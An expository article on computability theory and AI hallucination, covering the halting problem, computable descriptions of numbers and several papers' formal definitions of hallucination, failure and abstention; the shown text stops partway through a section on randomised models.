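# Why an AI system that must always answer will sometimes be confidently wrong: computability limits with an error tolerance

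## Algorithms, described numbers and the halting problem

For some precisely stated problems, no computer program gives an acceptable answer to every instance, even if any answer within a fixed distance of a correct one is acceptable. A system that answers every instance of such a problem will therefore get some of them wrong. A faster computer, more memory or more training does not help, because the limit holds for every possible program. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, proved that for a family of small optimisation problems, a system that always gives a plausible answer will be wrong on infinitely many inputs, however much storage and running time it has. Such results belong to computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what algorithms can and cannot do.

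### Turing machines

An algorithm is a procedure that a person or a machine can follow step by step without judgement. Proving that no algorithm solves a problem requires an exact definition of the term, and the usual one comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine with a paper tape divided into squares, each of them blank or bearing one symbol from a finite set. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of finitely many internal conditions. Its condition and the contents of that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. The machine's program is a finite table that lists what it does in each case. Turing's first example has four conditions and prints 010101… without end.

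Turing also showed how to write any such table as a whole number. He then constructed a universal machine, which reads the description of another machine from its tape and prints whatever that machine would print. A program can therefore be the input to another program.

Turing argued that these machines can carry out any calculating procedure. He started from a person working with pencil and paper, who takes in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, has finitely many distinguishable states of mind, and can stop at any time and leave a written note on how to continue. A machine can imitate each step such a person takes. Turing conceded that arguments of this sort appeal to intuition, but he also outlined a proof that his definition is equivalent to a very different one by the American logician Alonzo Church. The claim that both definitions capture all of computation is now called the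 Church–Turing thesis.

AI systems fall under the definition like any other software. A language model consists of a long but finite list of numbers and a fixed rule of arithmetic that turns input text into output text. Bastounis and colleagues define an AI as a function that a Turing machine can compute, and use "AI" and "algorithm" interchangeably. For systems that draw random numbers, they give the machine an extra tape of random symbols. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, treats a system purely as a function from inputs to outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the system is neural, symbolic or statistical inside. A Turing machine never runs out of tape or time, so it can do everything a physical computer can do and more. A proof that no Turing machine solves a problem therefore applies to every data centre too.

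### Halting, deciding and listing

In the modern convention, a program either halts, meaning it stops and leaves an output, or runs forever. An onlooker cannot always tell which it will do. If the tape, the scanned square and the condition are all the same as at an earlier step, the machine is in a loop and will never halt. But some endless runs never repeat. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) describes a program that searches for twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and prints one digit for each new pair. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are not, the program will eventually print its last digit, then keep searching larger and larger numbers without falling into a loop.

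A yes-or-no question about a collection of inputs is *decidable* if some algorithm halts on every input with the correct answer, and *undecidable* if no algorithm does. "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable, since trial division always finishes. So is the truth of statements in Presburger arithmetic, a formal theory of the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which Imamura cites as a standard case. Only a question with infinitely many inputs can be undecidable, because for any finite list of inputs there is a program with the right answers typed in, even if nobody knows which program that is.

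A set is *listable*, or computably enumerable, if some program prints all its members, in any order and with no time limit, and prints nothing else. The programs that halt form a listable set. We can list them by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, printing the name of each program once it has halted. Every halting program eventually appears on the list, but a program's absence so far doesn't show whether it will appear later or never.

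If the programs that run forever could also be listed, one could run both lists side by side until the program in question appeared on one of them, which would show whether it halts. Turing reasoned in this way about mathematical proof. A machine can list all the provable formulas of a logical system, so if for each formula either it or its negation were provable, one could use the list to decide which formulas are provable. As Imamura describes, if two listable sets share no members and some inputs belong to neither, the side-by-side procedure answers correctly on members of either set and runs forever on all other inputs.

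### Why no program decides halting

The halting problem asks, for a program *p* and an input *x*, whether *p* halts on *x*. Suppose that someone offers a program *H* that decides it. On every pair (*p*, *x*), *H* halts and outputs "halts" or "runs forever", always correctly. With *H* as a component one can write another program, *q*, which takes a program *p* as its input and works as follows:

1. Run *H* on the pair (*p*, *p*), to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own text.
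2. If *H* outputs "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If *H* outputs "runs forever", stop at once.

When *q* runs with its own text as the input, *H* is wrong whichever answer it gives. If *H* outputs "halts" for the pair (*q*, *q*), then *q* goes into its loop, and if *H* outputs "runs forever", then *q* stops. Because such a *q* can be built from any *H*, no program decides the halting problem.

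For any candidate *H*, the argument constructs a specific pair, (*q*, *q*), on which *H* fails, and *q* is only a few lines longer than *H*. If the right answer for (*q*, *q*) is built into *H*, the argument constructs a new *q* on which the improved version fails. A candidate that always answers must be wrong on infinitely many pairs, because if it were wrong on only finitely many, a table of corrections would turn it into a correct program, and no correct program exists. The proof applies however fast *H* runs. *H* can avoid a wrong verdict on (*q*, *q*) only by giving no verdict, which a chatbot that must reply yes or no to every question about halting cannot do.

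Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the problem nor the self-referring argument in his 1936 paper, whose machines are meant to print digits forever. Turing proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will print infinitely many digits. From this he derived that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a particular symbol, say 0. This second question is very nearly the halting problem, since one can alter any program to print a special symbol only just before it halts. The self-referring argument appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 *Introduction to Metamathematics*, and the phrase "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 *Computability and Unsolvability*. Hamkins and Nenu still consider it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

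### Numbers given by programs

Most real numbers have infinitely many digits, so a program cannot take one as input in full, but it can take another program that produces the number digit by digit. In his paper, Turing defined a number as computable if a machine can write down its decimal expansion. π and e are computable, and so is every real root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients.

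Hamkins and Nenu use a sum to show why producing numbers digit by digit is awkward. Suppose one program prints 0.222…, another prints 0.777…, and a third adds them. As long as the pattern lasts, the sum looks like 0.999…. If the next pair of digits to break the pattern adds up to ten or more, the carry runs all the way back and the sum should have begun with 1.000…. If that pair adds up to less than nine, the sum is below 1 and should have begun with 0.9. The adding program therefore cannot safely print even its first digit. This holds for any adding program, because the second program can be written to make it fail. The second program prints 7s while simulating the adding program on this same sum. If the adding program prints 0.9…, the second program switches to 8s, and if it prints 1.0…, the second program switches to 0s. The first digit of the sum is wrong either way, through the same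 kind of self-reference as in the halting proof.

The definition in use today avoids the trouble by using approximations instead of digits. A *description* of a number *a* is a program that, given a whole number *n*, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of *a*. A program can then find *a* + *b* to within 2⁻ⁿ by obtaining *a* and *b* each to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ and adding the two fractions, because the two errors total at most 2⁻ⁿ. Both definitions make the same numbers computable and differ only in the form in which a program receives a number. Bastounis and colleagues use descriptions for all the inputs in their main theorem, even though those inputs are rational numbers that could be written out exactly.

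### Different descriptions of the same number

A number has many descriptions. Here are two for the number 1:

- Program *A* returns 1, whatever *n* is.
- Program *B* returns 0.99…9 with *n* nines, which differs from 1 by 10⁻ⁿ and so by no more than 2⁻ⁿ.

There are infinitely many others, since one can add useless lines to any program, as Turing remarked of his own tables. Anyone who reads *A* and *B* can prove that they describe the same number, but the difficulty is finding one method that works for every pair of descriptions.

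A system cannot always decide from approximations alone whether two described numbers are equal. Suppose it requests approximations from both descriptions for every *n* up to 1,000, and every reply is 1. Both numbers may be 1, or one may be 1 and the other 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰¹, because 1 is a permissible approximation to that number at every precision the system has tried. If the system stops there and declares the numbers equal, it will do so in both cases and be wrong in the second. Raising the limit to a million doesn't solve the problem, because the numbers could still differ by an amount too small to detect at that precision.

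A system that receives a description can examine the program's text as well as run it, but because of the halting problem, this does not help in general either. Take any program *p* and input *x*, and write a program *C* that, given *n*, runs *p* on *x* for *n* steps. If *p* has not halted by then, *C* returns 1. If *p* halted at step *k* ≤ *n*, *C* returns 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

*C* is always a legitimate description. If *p* never halts, *C* returns 1 every time and describes 1. If *p* halts at step 5, for example, *C* describes 1 − 1/32. It returns that value exactly from *n* = 5 onwards, and its earlier replies of 1 are off by 1/32, which is within the error allowed for *n* up to 4. So *C* describes 1 if and only if *p* runs forever. An algorithm that could tell from the text of any two descriptions whether they describe the same number could decide the halting problem by comparing *C* with *A*, so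 no such algorithm exists.

If two described numbers differ, an algorithm can confirm this by computing increasingly precise approximations. Once the two fractions for the same *n* lie more than 2 × 2⁻ⁿ apart, the numbers cannot be equal. For 1 and 0.96875, this happens by *n* = 8 at the latest. An algorithm can therefore list exactly the pairs of descriptions that describe different numbers, but no algorithm can list exactly the pairs that describe the same number.

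Some questions about described numbers are decidable. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which the number of polar bears in the Sahara equals zero times a described number. A program can answer zero without knowing what the described number is. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, on the inputs of their theorem, no algorithm can match every description to the number it describes, even when given a correct solution to the optimisation problem. Solving a problem is therefore a different task from identifying its inputs, and whether an algorithm can solve it depends on the problem.

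### Computational problems

A *computational problem*, as Bastounis and colleagues define it, has a set of inputs Ω and a solution map Ξ that assigns each input its correct answer or answers. The answers lie in a space with a distance between any two points, so we can measure how far an output is from a correct answer. In the halting problem, each input consists of a program and an input for it, and the only possible answers are yes and no. The problems in their theorem are optimisation problems, such as finding non-negative numbers with the smallest possible sum that satisfy given linear equations.

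The solution map may assign several correct answers to one input. "Name a prime number" has infinitely many, and a system solves the problem by giving any one of them. Someone can therefore know one correct answer without knowing the others, so a person who knows only that 7 is correct cannot conclude that 11 is wrong.

When an input has several correct answers, the error of an output is its distance from the nearest one. For an input ι and an output *y*, the error is the infimum (in simple cases the minimum) of the distances *d*(*y*, ξ) over all correct answers ξ in Ξ(ι). Suppose the task is to give a number whose square is 4, so the correct answers are 2 and −2. The output 1.9 is 0.1 away from 2 and 3.9 away from −2, so its error is 0.1. The output 0 has an error of 2, even though it is the average of the two correct answers.

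Any problem that takes numbers as inputs has a second version that takes descriptions of the numbers instead. The correct answers stay the same, since they depend only on the numbers described, but there are far more inputs. For example, the pair 1 and 1/2 is a single input in the first version, but the second version has a separate input for every pair of programs in which one describes 1 and the other describes 1/2. An algorithm for the second version has to find an acceptable answer for each of these pairs from the programs alone.

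## Failing, hallucinating and abstaining: the definitions

Everyday uses of "hallucination" can cover any false statement by a chatbot, only an invented one, or even gibberish. Bastounis and colleagues first define an output's error as its distance from the nearest correct answer. They then distinguish wrong answers that would suit some other question from wrong answers that would suit none. They have one rule for running forever and another for saying "I don't know".

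We can test the definitions on a variant of one of their examples. A patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver *a*₁ and *a*₂ per second. How long should each treatment run to minimize the total time? An answer is a pair of nonnegative durations (*x*₁, *x*₂) with *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ = 1. The quickest plan uses only the faster treatment, so the correct answer is (1/*a*₁, 0) if the first is faster and (0, 1/*a*₂) if the second is. Suppose that in every input one rate is exactly 0.5 and the other is higher, up to 0.51. Since 1/0.51 is about 1.96, every correct answer then lies within 0.04 of (2, 0) or (0, 2). For now, we exclude the case in which both rates equal 0.5.

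The distance between two plans is the difference between their first durations or between their second durations, whichever is larger. This is one of the distances the main theorem allows. The tolerance κ is 0.1, as in the theorem.

### Correct answers, failures and abstentions

Γ(ι) denotes the output of an algorithm Γ on the input ι, and dist(Γ(ι), Ξ(ι)) denotes the error of that output. Γ is *κ-correct* on ι if it halts with an error of at most κ. It *κ-fails* on ι if its error is greater than κ or if it never halts. Bastounis and colleagues set the error to infinity when Γ never halts, so the inequality dist(Γ(ι), Ξ(ι)) > κ covers both kinds of failure.

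Many problems need a tolerance because a program must print fractions, but the only correct answer may be irrational, such as √2. In that case, every program would fail with κ = 0. Yes-or-no problems don't need a tolerance, since an answer is either right or wrong.

Some systems may also print "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues treat these as a separate type of AI, whose possible outputs are the usual answers and this message. By convention, the message has an error of zero, which only keeps an abstention from counting as a failure and does not make it a right answer. They define a trustworthy system as one that is within the tolerance whenever it does not abstain, and there they treat being correct and abstaining as different outcomes. Read literally, however, their definition of κ-correct would include abstentions, because it is just "does not κ-fail".

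Under this convention, a system that abstains on every input has a perfect record but is useless. To judge a system that can abstain, we also need to know which inputs it gives definite answers to. Imamura calls a system *sound* if none of its definite answers is wrong, and says that it *covers* a set of inputs if it gives a definite answer to each of them.

Abstaining also differs from running forever, although neither produces an answer. Someone waiting for a program that will never halt can't always tell whether it is just slow, whereas "I don't know" ends the wait. Imamura therefore treats abstention as an explicit output that the user can observe.

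### Hallucinations

Let Ξ(Ω) be the set of all correct answers to all inputs of the problem, and let *B*κ of a set be everything within κ of one of its members. Γ *κ-hallucinates* on ι if it halts and

Γ(ι) ∈ *B*κ(Ξ(Ω)) \ *B*κ(Ξ(ι)).

In words, the output is close enough to a correct answer for some input of the problem, but not for the given input. The table applies the definitions to five possible outcomes when the rates are 0.51 and 0.5, for which the correct answer is about (1.96, 0).

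| Output | Error | Does the system fail? | Does it hallucinate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.04 | No | No |
| (0, 2) | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| (50, 50) | 50 | Yes | No |
| None, because the program never halts | Infinite | Yes | No |
| "I don't know" | 0, by convention | No | No |

The output (0, 2) is a hallucination because it would be an acceptable answer if the rates were 0.5 and 0.51. The output (50, 50) is a worse failure for the patient, since it would give about fifty times the intended dose, but it is not a hallucination because no input of the problem has a correct answer near it.

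In this formalism, an output is therefore "plausible" if it would be correct, to within κ, for at least one input of the problem. Plausibility depends on which inputs the problem includes, not on how convincing the output looks to a reader. For example, the output (1, 1), a compromise between (2, 0) and (0, 2), has an error of 1 on every input described so far, so it always fails. It never counts as a hallucination, because no correct answer lies within 0.1 of it. Suppose the problem also includes the input in which both rates are 0.5. On that input, every way of dividing two seconds between the treatments is equally quick, so (1, 1) is one of the correct answers. Printing (1, 1) on any of the old inputs then counts as a hallucination, although the system and those inputs are the same as before.

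### When failing and hallucinating coincide

Every hallucination is a failure, since the output is more than κ away from every correct answer for the input. Some failures, such as (50, 50) and the endless run, are not hallucinations. If a system always gives a plausible output, however, all its failures are hallucinations.

Bastounis and colleagues call an algorithm *within the α-range* of Ξ if dist(Γ(ι), Ξ(Ω)) ≤ α for every input ι. Each of its outputs then lies within α of a correct answer to some input or other. Such an algorithm always halts, because an endless run would have infinite distance. If α is smaller than κ, the algorithm κ-fails on an input exactly when it κ-hallucinates on it. The proof takes a few steps:

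1. Suppose Γ κ-fails on ι. Since Γ always halts, it must have failed by printing an output more than κ away from every correct answer for ι.
2. Because Γ is within the α-range, and α is smaller than κ, that output lies within κ of a correct answer for some input ι′.
3. The input ι′ cannot be ι itself, by step 1. The output is thus acceptable for ι′ and unacceptable for ι, which makes it a hallucination.

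Bastounis and colleagues also allow α = κ. Step 2 then requires a nearest correct answer, which does not always exist. If the dosage problem excludes the input with equal rates, correct answers come arbitrarily close to (2, 0) without reaching it. The output (2.1, 0) is then more than 0.1 away from each of them, although the infimum of the distances is exactly 0.1. This output fails on every input without being a hallucination on any. If the equal-rates input is included, (2, 0) is a correct answer and the exception disappears.

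The impossibility proofs show that every algorithm fails somewhere, but not whether it gives a believable wrong answer, gives an absurd one or runs forever. For example, a program that prints the absurd answer (50, 50) for every patient never hallucinates. By the equivalence, a system that always gives a plausible answer can fail only by hallucinating, so the proofs imply that it hallucinates somewhere.

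Giving absurd answers instead of hallucinating doesn't really help, at least in the dosage problem. For any system that always halts, one can add a filter that replaces implausible outputs with (2, 0). Plausibility is easy to check because all the plausible plans lie in a small known region. An implausible output was already a failure, and its replacement may happen to be right, so the filtered system fails on no more inputs than the original did. Every failure that remains is a hallucination.

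For yes-or-no problems, Bastounis and colleagues drop κ and say that a system hallucinates whenever it halts with the wrong answer. Failing and hallucinating are therefore the same for a system that always answers yes or no.

### Lucky answers, harmless errors and hedges

A system that ignores its input and always prints (2, 0) is κ-correct for every patient whose first treatment is faster and hallucinates for every patient whose second treatment is faster. Its correct answers are luck, but they count because the definitions depend only on the input and the output. A system can therefore be correct on an input without working out the answer. This makes an impossibility proof stronger, because if every algorithm fails on some inputs even when lucky answers count, no method of guessing can succeed on all inputs.

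An answer can also be a hallucination and do little damage. For the rates 0.51 and 0.5, the plan (0, 2) delivers a dose of exactly 1 and takes 2 seconds, about 0.04 seconds longer than the quickest plan. The κ-correct plan (2, 0) also takes 2 seconds but overshoots the dose by 2 per cent, so a doctor might well prefer the hallucinated plan. The error of (0, 2) is still 2, because Bastounis and colleagues measure the distance between plans, not how much worse one plan works than another. That is the right measure for someone who needs to know which treatment is faster, but it is much too strict for someone who would accept any plan that is nearly as quick as possible.

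A system cannot hedge under these definitions. It can output only a point such as (0, 2) or, for some systems, "I don't know". It cannot output "probably (0, 2)", so it must either output (0, 2), with the error counted in full if that is wrong, or abstain if it is allowed to. It also cannot output "either (2, 0) or (0, 2)". We could define a new problem that accepts this answer, but a program could then give it for every patient with unequal rates and always be right, without identifying which treatment any of them should use.

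Real chatbots can do more than give a definite answer or abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with the vaguer "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. They mention that a chatbot can also signal uncertainty by leaving out details or asking the user a question, and concede that classifying responses as correct, incorrect or "I don't know" is incomplete.

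### What "confident" means

In the sense relevant to the theorems of Bastounis and colleagues, a system is confidently wrong if it gives a definite answer outside the tolerance, whether it could have abstained or must always answer. Unlike the ordinary meaning of "confident", this doesn't depend on how sure the system seems, or on any probability it attaches to the answer.

Kalai and colleagues do use degrees of confidence, by which they mean the probability that an answer is correct. They propose that tests of language models should state a threshold *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With probability *p* of being correct, the expected score for answering is

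*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, for example, a mistake costs 3 points. A system that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 60 per cent sure can expect to lose 0.6 and does better to abstain. At *t* = 0 mistakes cost nothing, and even a wild guess is worth making.

The definitions of Bastounis and colleagues do not distinguish between a system that prints (0, 2) with 60 per cent confidence and one that prints it with 99 per cent confidence. A system can still use degrees of belief internally. For example, a program may estimate *p* and abstain whenever the estimate is below 0.75. It then counts as an algorithm that sometimes prints "I don't know", and the definitions apply to what it prints, however it arrived at the estimate.

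### Three other definitions

Other authors draw the line around hallucination elsewhere, and some disputes about whether hallucination is inevitable come down to this.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the broadest definition. It assumes a ground-truth function *f* that gives the one correct output *f*(*s*) for every input string *s*. For a language model *h*, *h*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the model's state after *i* training examples. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, for every *i*, there is at least one string *s* with *h*⁽ⁱ⁾(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*). The definition applies to a model over its whole training, not to a single answer. A model doesn't hallucinate in this sense only if, in some state, it agrees with *f* on every string.

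Any output that differs from *f*'s is a hallucination, since the definition has no tolerance and no test of plausibility. Gibberish counts, and so does a correct answer in different words. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the question is whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, and the correct output is "Fish." Taken literally, the definition would make "A shark is a fish" a hallucination. "I don't know" would be one too, unless *f* prescribes it for that question.

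Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects to both of these consequences. He argues that allowing only one correct string per question is too strict, because many sentences can express the same meaning, and that an admission of ignorance should not simply count as a wrong answer. He also denies that all errors are hallucinations. He says a model that gives Chang'an as the capital of China has outdated knowledge, and he reserves the term "hallucination" for misremembering the training data or generalising wrongly beyond it. That distinction depends on the source of an error, which none of the formal definitions includes. The objection about wording applies less to Bastounis and colleagues, whose solution map may assign several correct answers to an input.

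Imamura's definition is the narrowest. Each question is whether a number *x* belongs to a set *A*, and the system must reply yes, no or "abstain". It hallucinates if it replies no when *x* is in *A* or yes when *x* is not. An abstention is never a hallucination, and absurd replies cannot occur because the system has only three possible outputs. On yes-or-no questions, this definition agrees with that of Bastounis and colleagues. Imamura says it is not meant to cover every use of the word "hallucination".

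Kalai and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They divide a set of plausible strings into valid ones and errors. The model assigns probabilities to these strings, and its error rate is the total probability of the errors. This lets them study how often a model goes wrong as well as whether it ever does. In their model of arbitrary facts, the valid responses to a question are the right answer and "I don't know", so a question about someone's birthday has two valid responses and 364 errors. They leave nonsense out of the main analysis on the grounds that the best models rarely produce it, but show that their bound also holds if nonsense counts towards the error rate.

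Kalai and colleagues use "plausible" differently from Bastounis and colleagues. The difference doesn't matter for birthdays, since every date is somebody's birthday, but it does when a model makes something up. When Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, DeepSeek replied "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning". This is a hallucination in the everyday sense and a plausible falsehood as Kalai and colleagues use the term. If the problem is to name the title of any given person's dissertation, and titles must match exactly, Bastounis and colleagues' definition counts a wrong title as a hallucination only if it is the right answer for someone else. So if nobody ever wrote a dissertation with the title DeepSeek gave, its reply is a failure but not a hallucination. Attributing the title of somebody else's dissertation to Kalai would be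 a hallucination under both definitions.

The table sets the four formal definitions side by side.

| Output | Bastounis and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Imamura | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that would suit another input | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination, if among the plausible strings |
| Nonsense | Failure only | Hallucination | Cannot occur | Outside the main analysis |
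| A second correct answer | Correct | Hallucination | Cannot occur | Valid |
| No output, ever | Failure only | Excluded by assumption | Excluded from the basic definition | Not modelled |
| "I don't know" | Neither failure nor hallucination | Hallucination, unless it is the ground truth | Not a hallucination | Valid in the model of arbitrary facts |

Whether a system free of hallucinations is possible depends on the last row. Kalai and colleagues describe one that anybody could build from a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to anything they don't cover. Kalai and colleagues offer it as a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable, which they attribute to Xu and colleagues, among others. Under the definition of Xu and colleagues, however, the same system hallucinates whenever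 it replies "I don't know" to a question that has an answer.

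## Why a forced yes or no must sometimes be wrong

The database with a calculator avoids errors by replying "I don't know" to almost everything. A system that must answer yes or no to every question cannot do this. Two different proofs, neither of which needs an error tolerance, show that such a system will sometimes be wrong. One starts from a question, such as whether a program halts, that no algorithm answers correctly for every input. The other starts from a list of systems and constructs a question that all of them get wrong, although some other program gets it right.

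### Questions that no algorithm decides

The argument from undecidability has four premises:

1. Every input has exactly one correct answer, yes or no.
2. The system is an algorithm.
3. The system always replies, and only with yes or no.
4. No algorithm gives the correct answer on every input.

If a system that satisfies premises 2 and 3 were never wrong, it would be the algorithm that premise 4 rules out, so it must be wrong on at least one input. For the halting problem, premise 1 holds because every program either halts or runs forever, even if nobody knows which. Premise 4 is the theorem about *H* and *q*.

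Imamura states the result for any set of whole numbers whose membership no algorithm decides. He also requires that an algorithm be able to write out the question "Is *x* in the set?" for every *x*. Otherwise the wording could reveal the answer, for example if only the questions about members contained the word "please". He calls the result trivial and treats it as standard background dating to the work of Church and Turing in the 1930s.

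As with the halting problem, the system must make infinitely many errors, since a table of corrections could fix any finite number. Consider a system that runs the given program for a million steps, then replies "halts" if the program has stopped and "runs forever" if it has not. Its "halts" replies are always right, but it is wrong about every program that stops later, such as one that counts to two million and then stops, and there are infinitely many of these. A high enough limit would correct any one of these errors, but every fixed limit, even a billion steps, leaves infinitely many others.

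The proof shows that every system gets some input wrong, but that input may be easy for another system. There is no input that every system gets wrong, because for any program, either a system that always replies "halts" or one that always replies "runs forever" is right.

### A truth that disagrees with every model on a list

Xu and colleagues use a computable ground-truth function *f*, so their argument does not need an undecidable question. They construct *f* by diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Given a list of models and a list of questions, they define *f* so that its answer differs from the first model's on the first question, from the second model's on the second, and so on.

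Suppose a hidden rule assigns yes or no to every whole number, and three models are each said to reproduce it. The replies on the diagonal are in bold.

| | Number 0 | Number 1 | Number 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: always yes | **yes** | yes | yes |
| Model B: yes if the number is even | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model C: always no | no | no | **no** |
| Hidden rule | no | yes | yes |

The bottom row reverses each bold reply, so model A is wrong about 0, model B about 1 and model C about 2. A fourth model that replies no to 0 and yes to every other number gets all three right. If we add it to the list, we extend the construction to the number 3. The new model replies yes to 3, so we set the correct answer there to no.

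Xu and colleagues' first theorem extends this to infinite lists and to training. They define a language model as any program that halts with an output on every string. They prove that for every computably enumerable set of language models, there is a computable *f* with respect to which every model in the set hallucinates after any number of training examples.

The proof covers all the states by merging them into one list, which begins with model 0 untrained, model 1 untrained, model 0 after one example, model 2 untrained, model 1 after one example and model 0 after two. The training examples come from *f*, and *f* depends on the trained models' replies. This is not circular if the examples arrive in the same order as the questions, because the state at place *k* in the list has then been trained on at most the answers to questions 0 to *k* − 1. Its reply to question *k* is therefore fixed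 before the construction chooses the correct answer to that question.

Xu and colleagues observe that all language models proposed so far run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A program can list a set that contains all polynomial-time models, so by the theorem one computable *f* defeats all of them, including those that nobody has built yet. This *f* takes longer than polynomial time to compute, because otherwise it would be on the list itself.

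However, no program can list exactly the programs that always halt. If one could, the diagonal construction would yield a computable *f* that disagrees with every always-halting program, including the one that computes *f*. Xu and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result for computable models in general, their third theorem: for each model, there is a computable *f* with respect to which all the model's states hallucinate.

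The second theorem strengthens the first from at least one error to infinitely many. Its proof needs the correct answer to question *i* to differ from the replies of all the models from 0 to *i*. This is always possible if an answer can be any string, but not with yes-or-no questions, because two models can give both possible replies, as A and B do about the number 1 in the table. The theorem still holds for yes-or-no questions if we contradict one model on each question, taking the models in the order A, then A and B, then A, B and C, and so on. Every model is then contradicted infinitely often.

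Xu and colleagues also give an example that uses only yes and no, which can be illustrated with a ranking of songs. After training on every comparison among the songs so far, a model must answer whether the second of two new songs ranks below the first. The ranking is then built to make the answer wrong. If the model answers yes, the second song is placed above the first, and if it answers no, below. Both new songs go above all the earlier ones, so the ranking stays consistent. A program can compute the whole ranking by simulating the model's training. So for every computable model, there is a computable ranking on which, for every *n*, the model gets the next pair wrong after seeing every comparison among the first 2*n* songs.

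### The model comes before the truth

The title *Hallucination is Inevitable* could stand for either of two claims:

- For every model, there is a computable truth that the model gets wrong somewhere.
- There is a computable truth that every model gets wrong somewhere.

Xu and colleagues prove the first claim. The second is false, because a computable truth is by definition one that some program computes. If we treat that program as a model that ignores its training, it never hallucinates with respect to that truth.

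In an appendix, however, Xu and colleagues prove that if a program can list a set of always-halting functions, a single model can learn any of them. For each function in the set, the model makes no more errors after seeing some finite collection of examples. One such model answers according to the first function on the list that fits all the examples so far. Suppose the list is the three rules in the table and the truth is "yes if the number is even". The example "0: yes" leaves rule A in place, but "1: no" eliminates it, and from then on the model follows rule B and is always right.

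They also prove a converse, that the truths any one model can learn always lie within a set of always-halting functions that a program can list. Together, the two results give an exact criterion for when one model can learn every truth in a family. The family of all computable truths does not meet this criterion, because no program can list the always-halting functions.

In the diagonal argument, some program can work out every answer, but the model does not know which one. No finite number of examples can identify that program if every computable rule remains possible. The halting problem is different because no program can work out the answer in every case, even though we know exactly what "halts" means.

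Outside help can therefore remove the second obstacle but not the first. Xu and colleagues say that their third theorem does not apply to a model that receives information about *f* from a source other than training examples, such as a database or rules written by a programmer. A model with access to a program for *f* could run it, but nobody can supply a program for the halting problem because none exists.

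### Objections to the constructed truth

Bowen Xu accepts that the theorems are formally valid but objects that any system will make errors in an adversarial world. In his example, a tester asks a model for 1 + 1. The model replies 2, and the tester says the answer is 3. After training on this correction, the model replies 3, and the tester says the answer is 4. This continues until the model replies "I don't know" and the tester rejects that too.

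The illustration slightly misrepresents the proof, because the tester keeps changing the answer to one question, whereas *f* has a single, fixed answer to each question. But the complaint is sound. The only basis for the answers in the bottom row of the table is that the models reply otherwise, and the ranking of two new songs has nothing to do with the ranking of the old ones. A person would do just as badly if the construction could predict their guesses.

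Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world because their formal world is part of the real one, but this doesn't show that a model must hallucinate in any particular use. A model that answers questions about chemistry is judged against one set of facts, the actual ones, and the theorem doesn't settle whether the model gets those wrong. Their narrower conclusion, that a model that learns only from input-output pairs will hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver, is easier to defend, provided "general" includes every computable rule that anybody might want it to learn.

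They do name some tasks that nobody designed to defeat a model, such as listing every string of length *n* over a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so for large *n* a model limited to polynomial time cannot print them all. All five models tested between December 2023 and May 2024, including versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3, failed at length 7. The complete answer at that length has only 128 strings and 896 characters, far fewer than the models could handle, so the time limit doesn't explain these failures.

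Bowen Xu also points out that a system can make infinitely many errors only if there are infinitely many questions. Real inputs have a maximum length, so their number is finite, and in theory a large enough training set could contain them all. He is right that the theorems do not rule this out, but covering just the strings of exactly 100 letters would take about 10¹⁴¹ entries.

The earlier paper partly answers his objection that "I don't know" should not count as an error. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to "useful" models, which must eventually answer some question outside their training data. A model that never answers does not hallucinate. A useful model may decline any number of questions first, but once it answers one outside its training data, the construction can make that answer wrong.

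This reply keeps the theorem true but weakens it. For the database with a calculator, the theorem then shows only that the calculator is wrong in some formal world where 3 + 8 is not 11. The calculator makes no errors in our own arithmetic, so the reply gives no reason to expect errors from a system that abstains whenever it cannot work out the answer. The halting argument does not let us choose what is true, but it also fails once the system can abstain, because premise 3 no longer holds.

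### A hierarchy of limits and an "oracle escape"

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025; also at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) extends these arguments to models that choose their replies at random. It describes a "hierarchy" of three limits: diagonalisation, uncomputability and information.

The proof for the halting problem is sound. Suppose a model gave the correct reply with probability at least 0.51 for all but finitely many programs. We could then write a program that looks up the exceptions in a table and, for every other input, computes the model's probabilities and prints the more likely reply. This program would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So for infinitely many programs, the model gives the correct reply with probability below 0.51.

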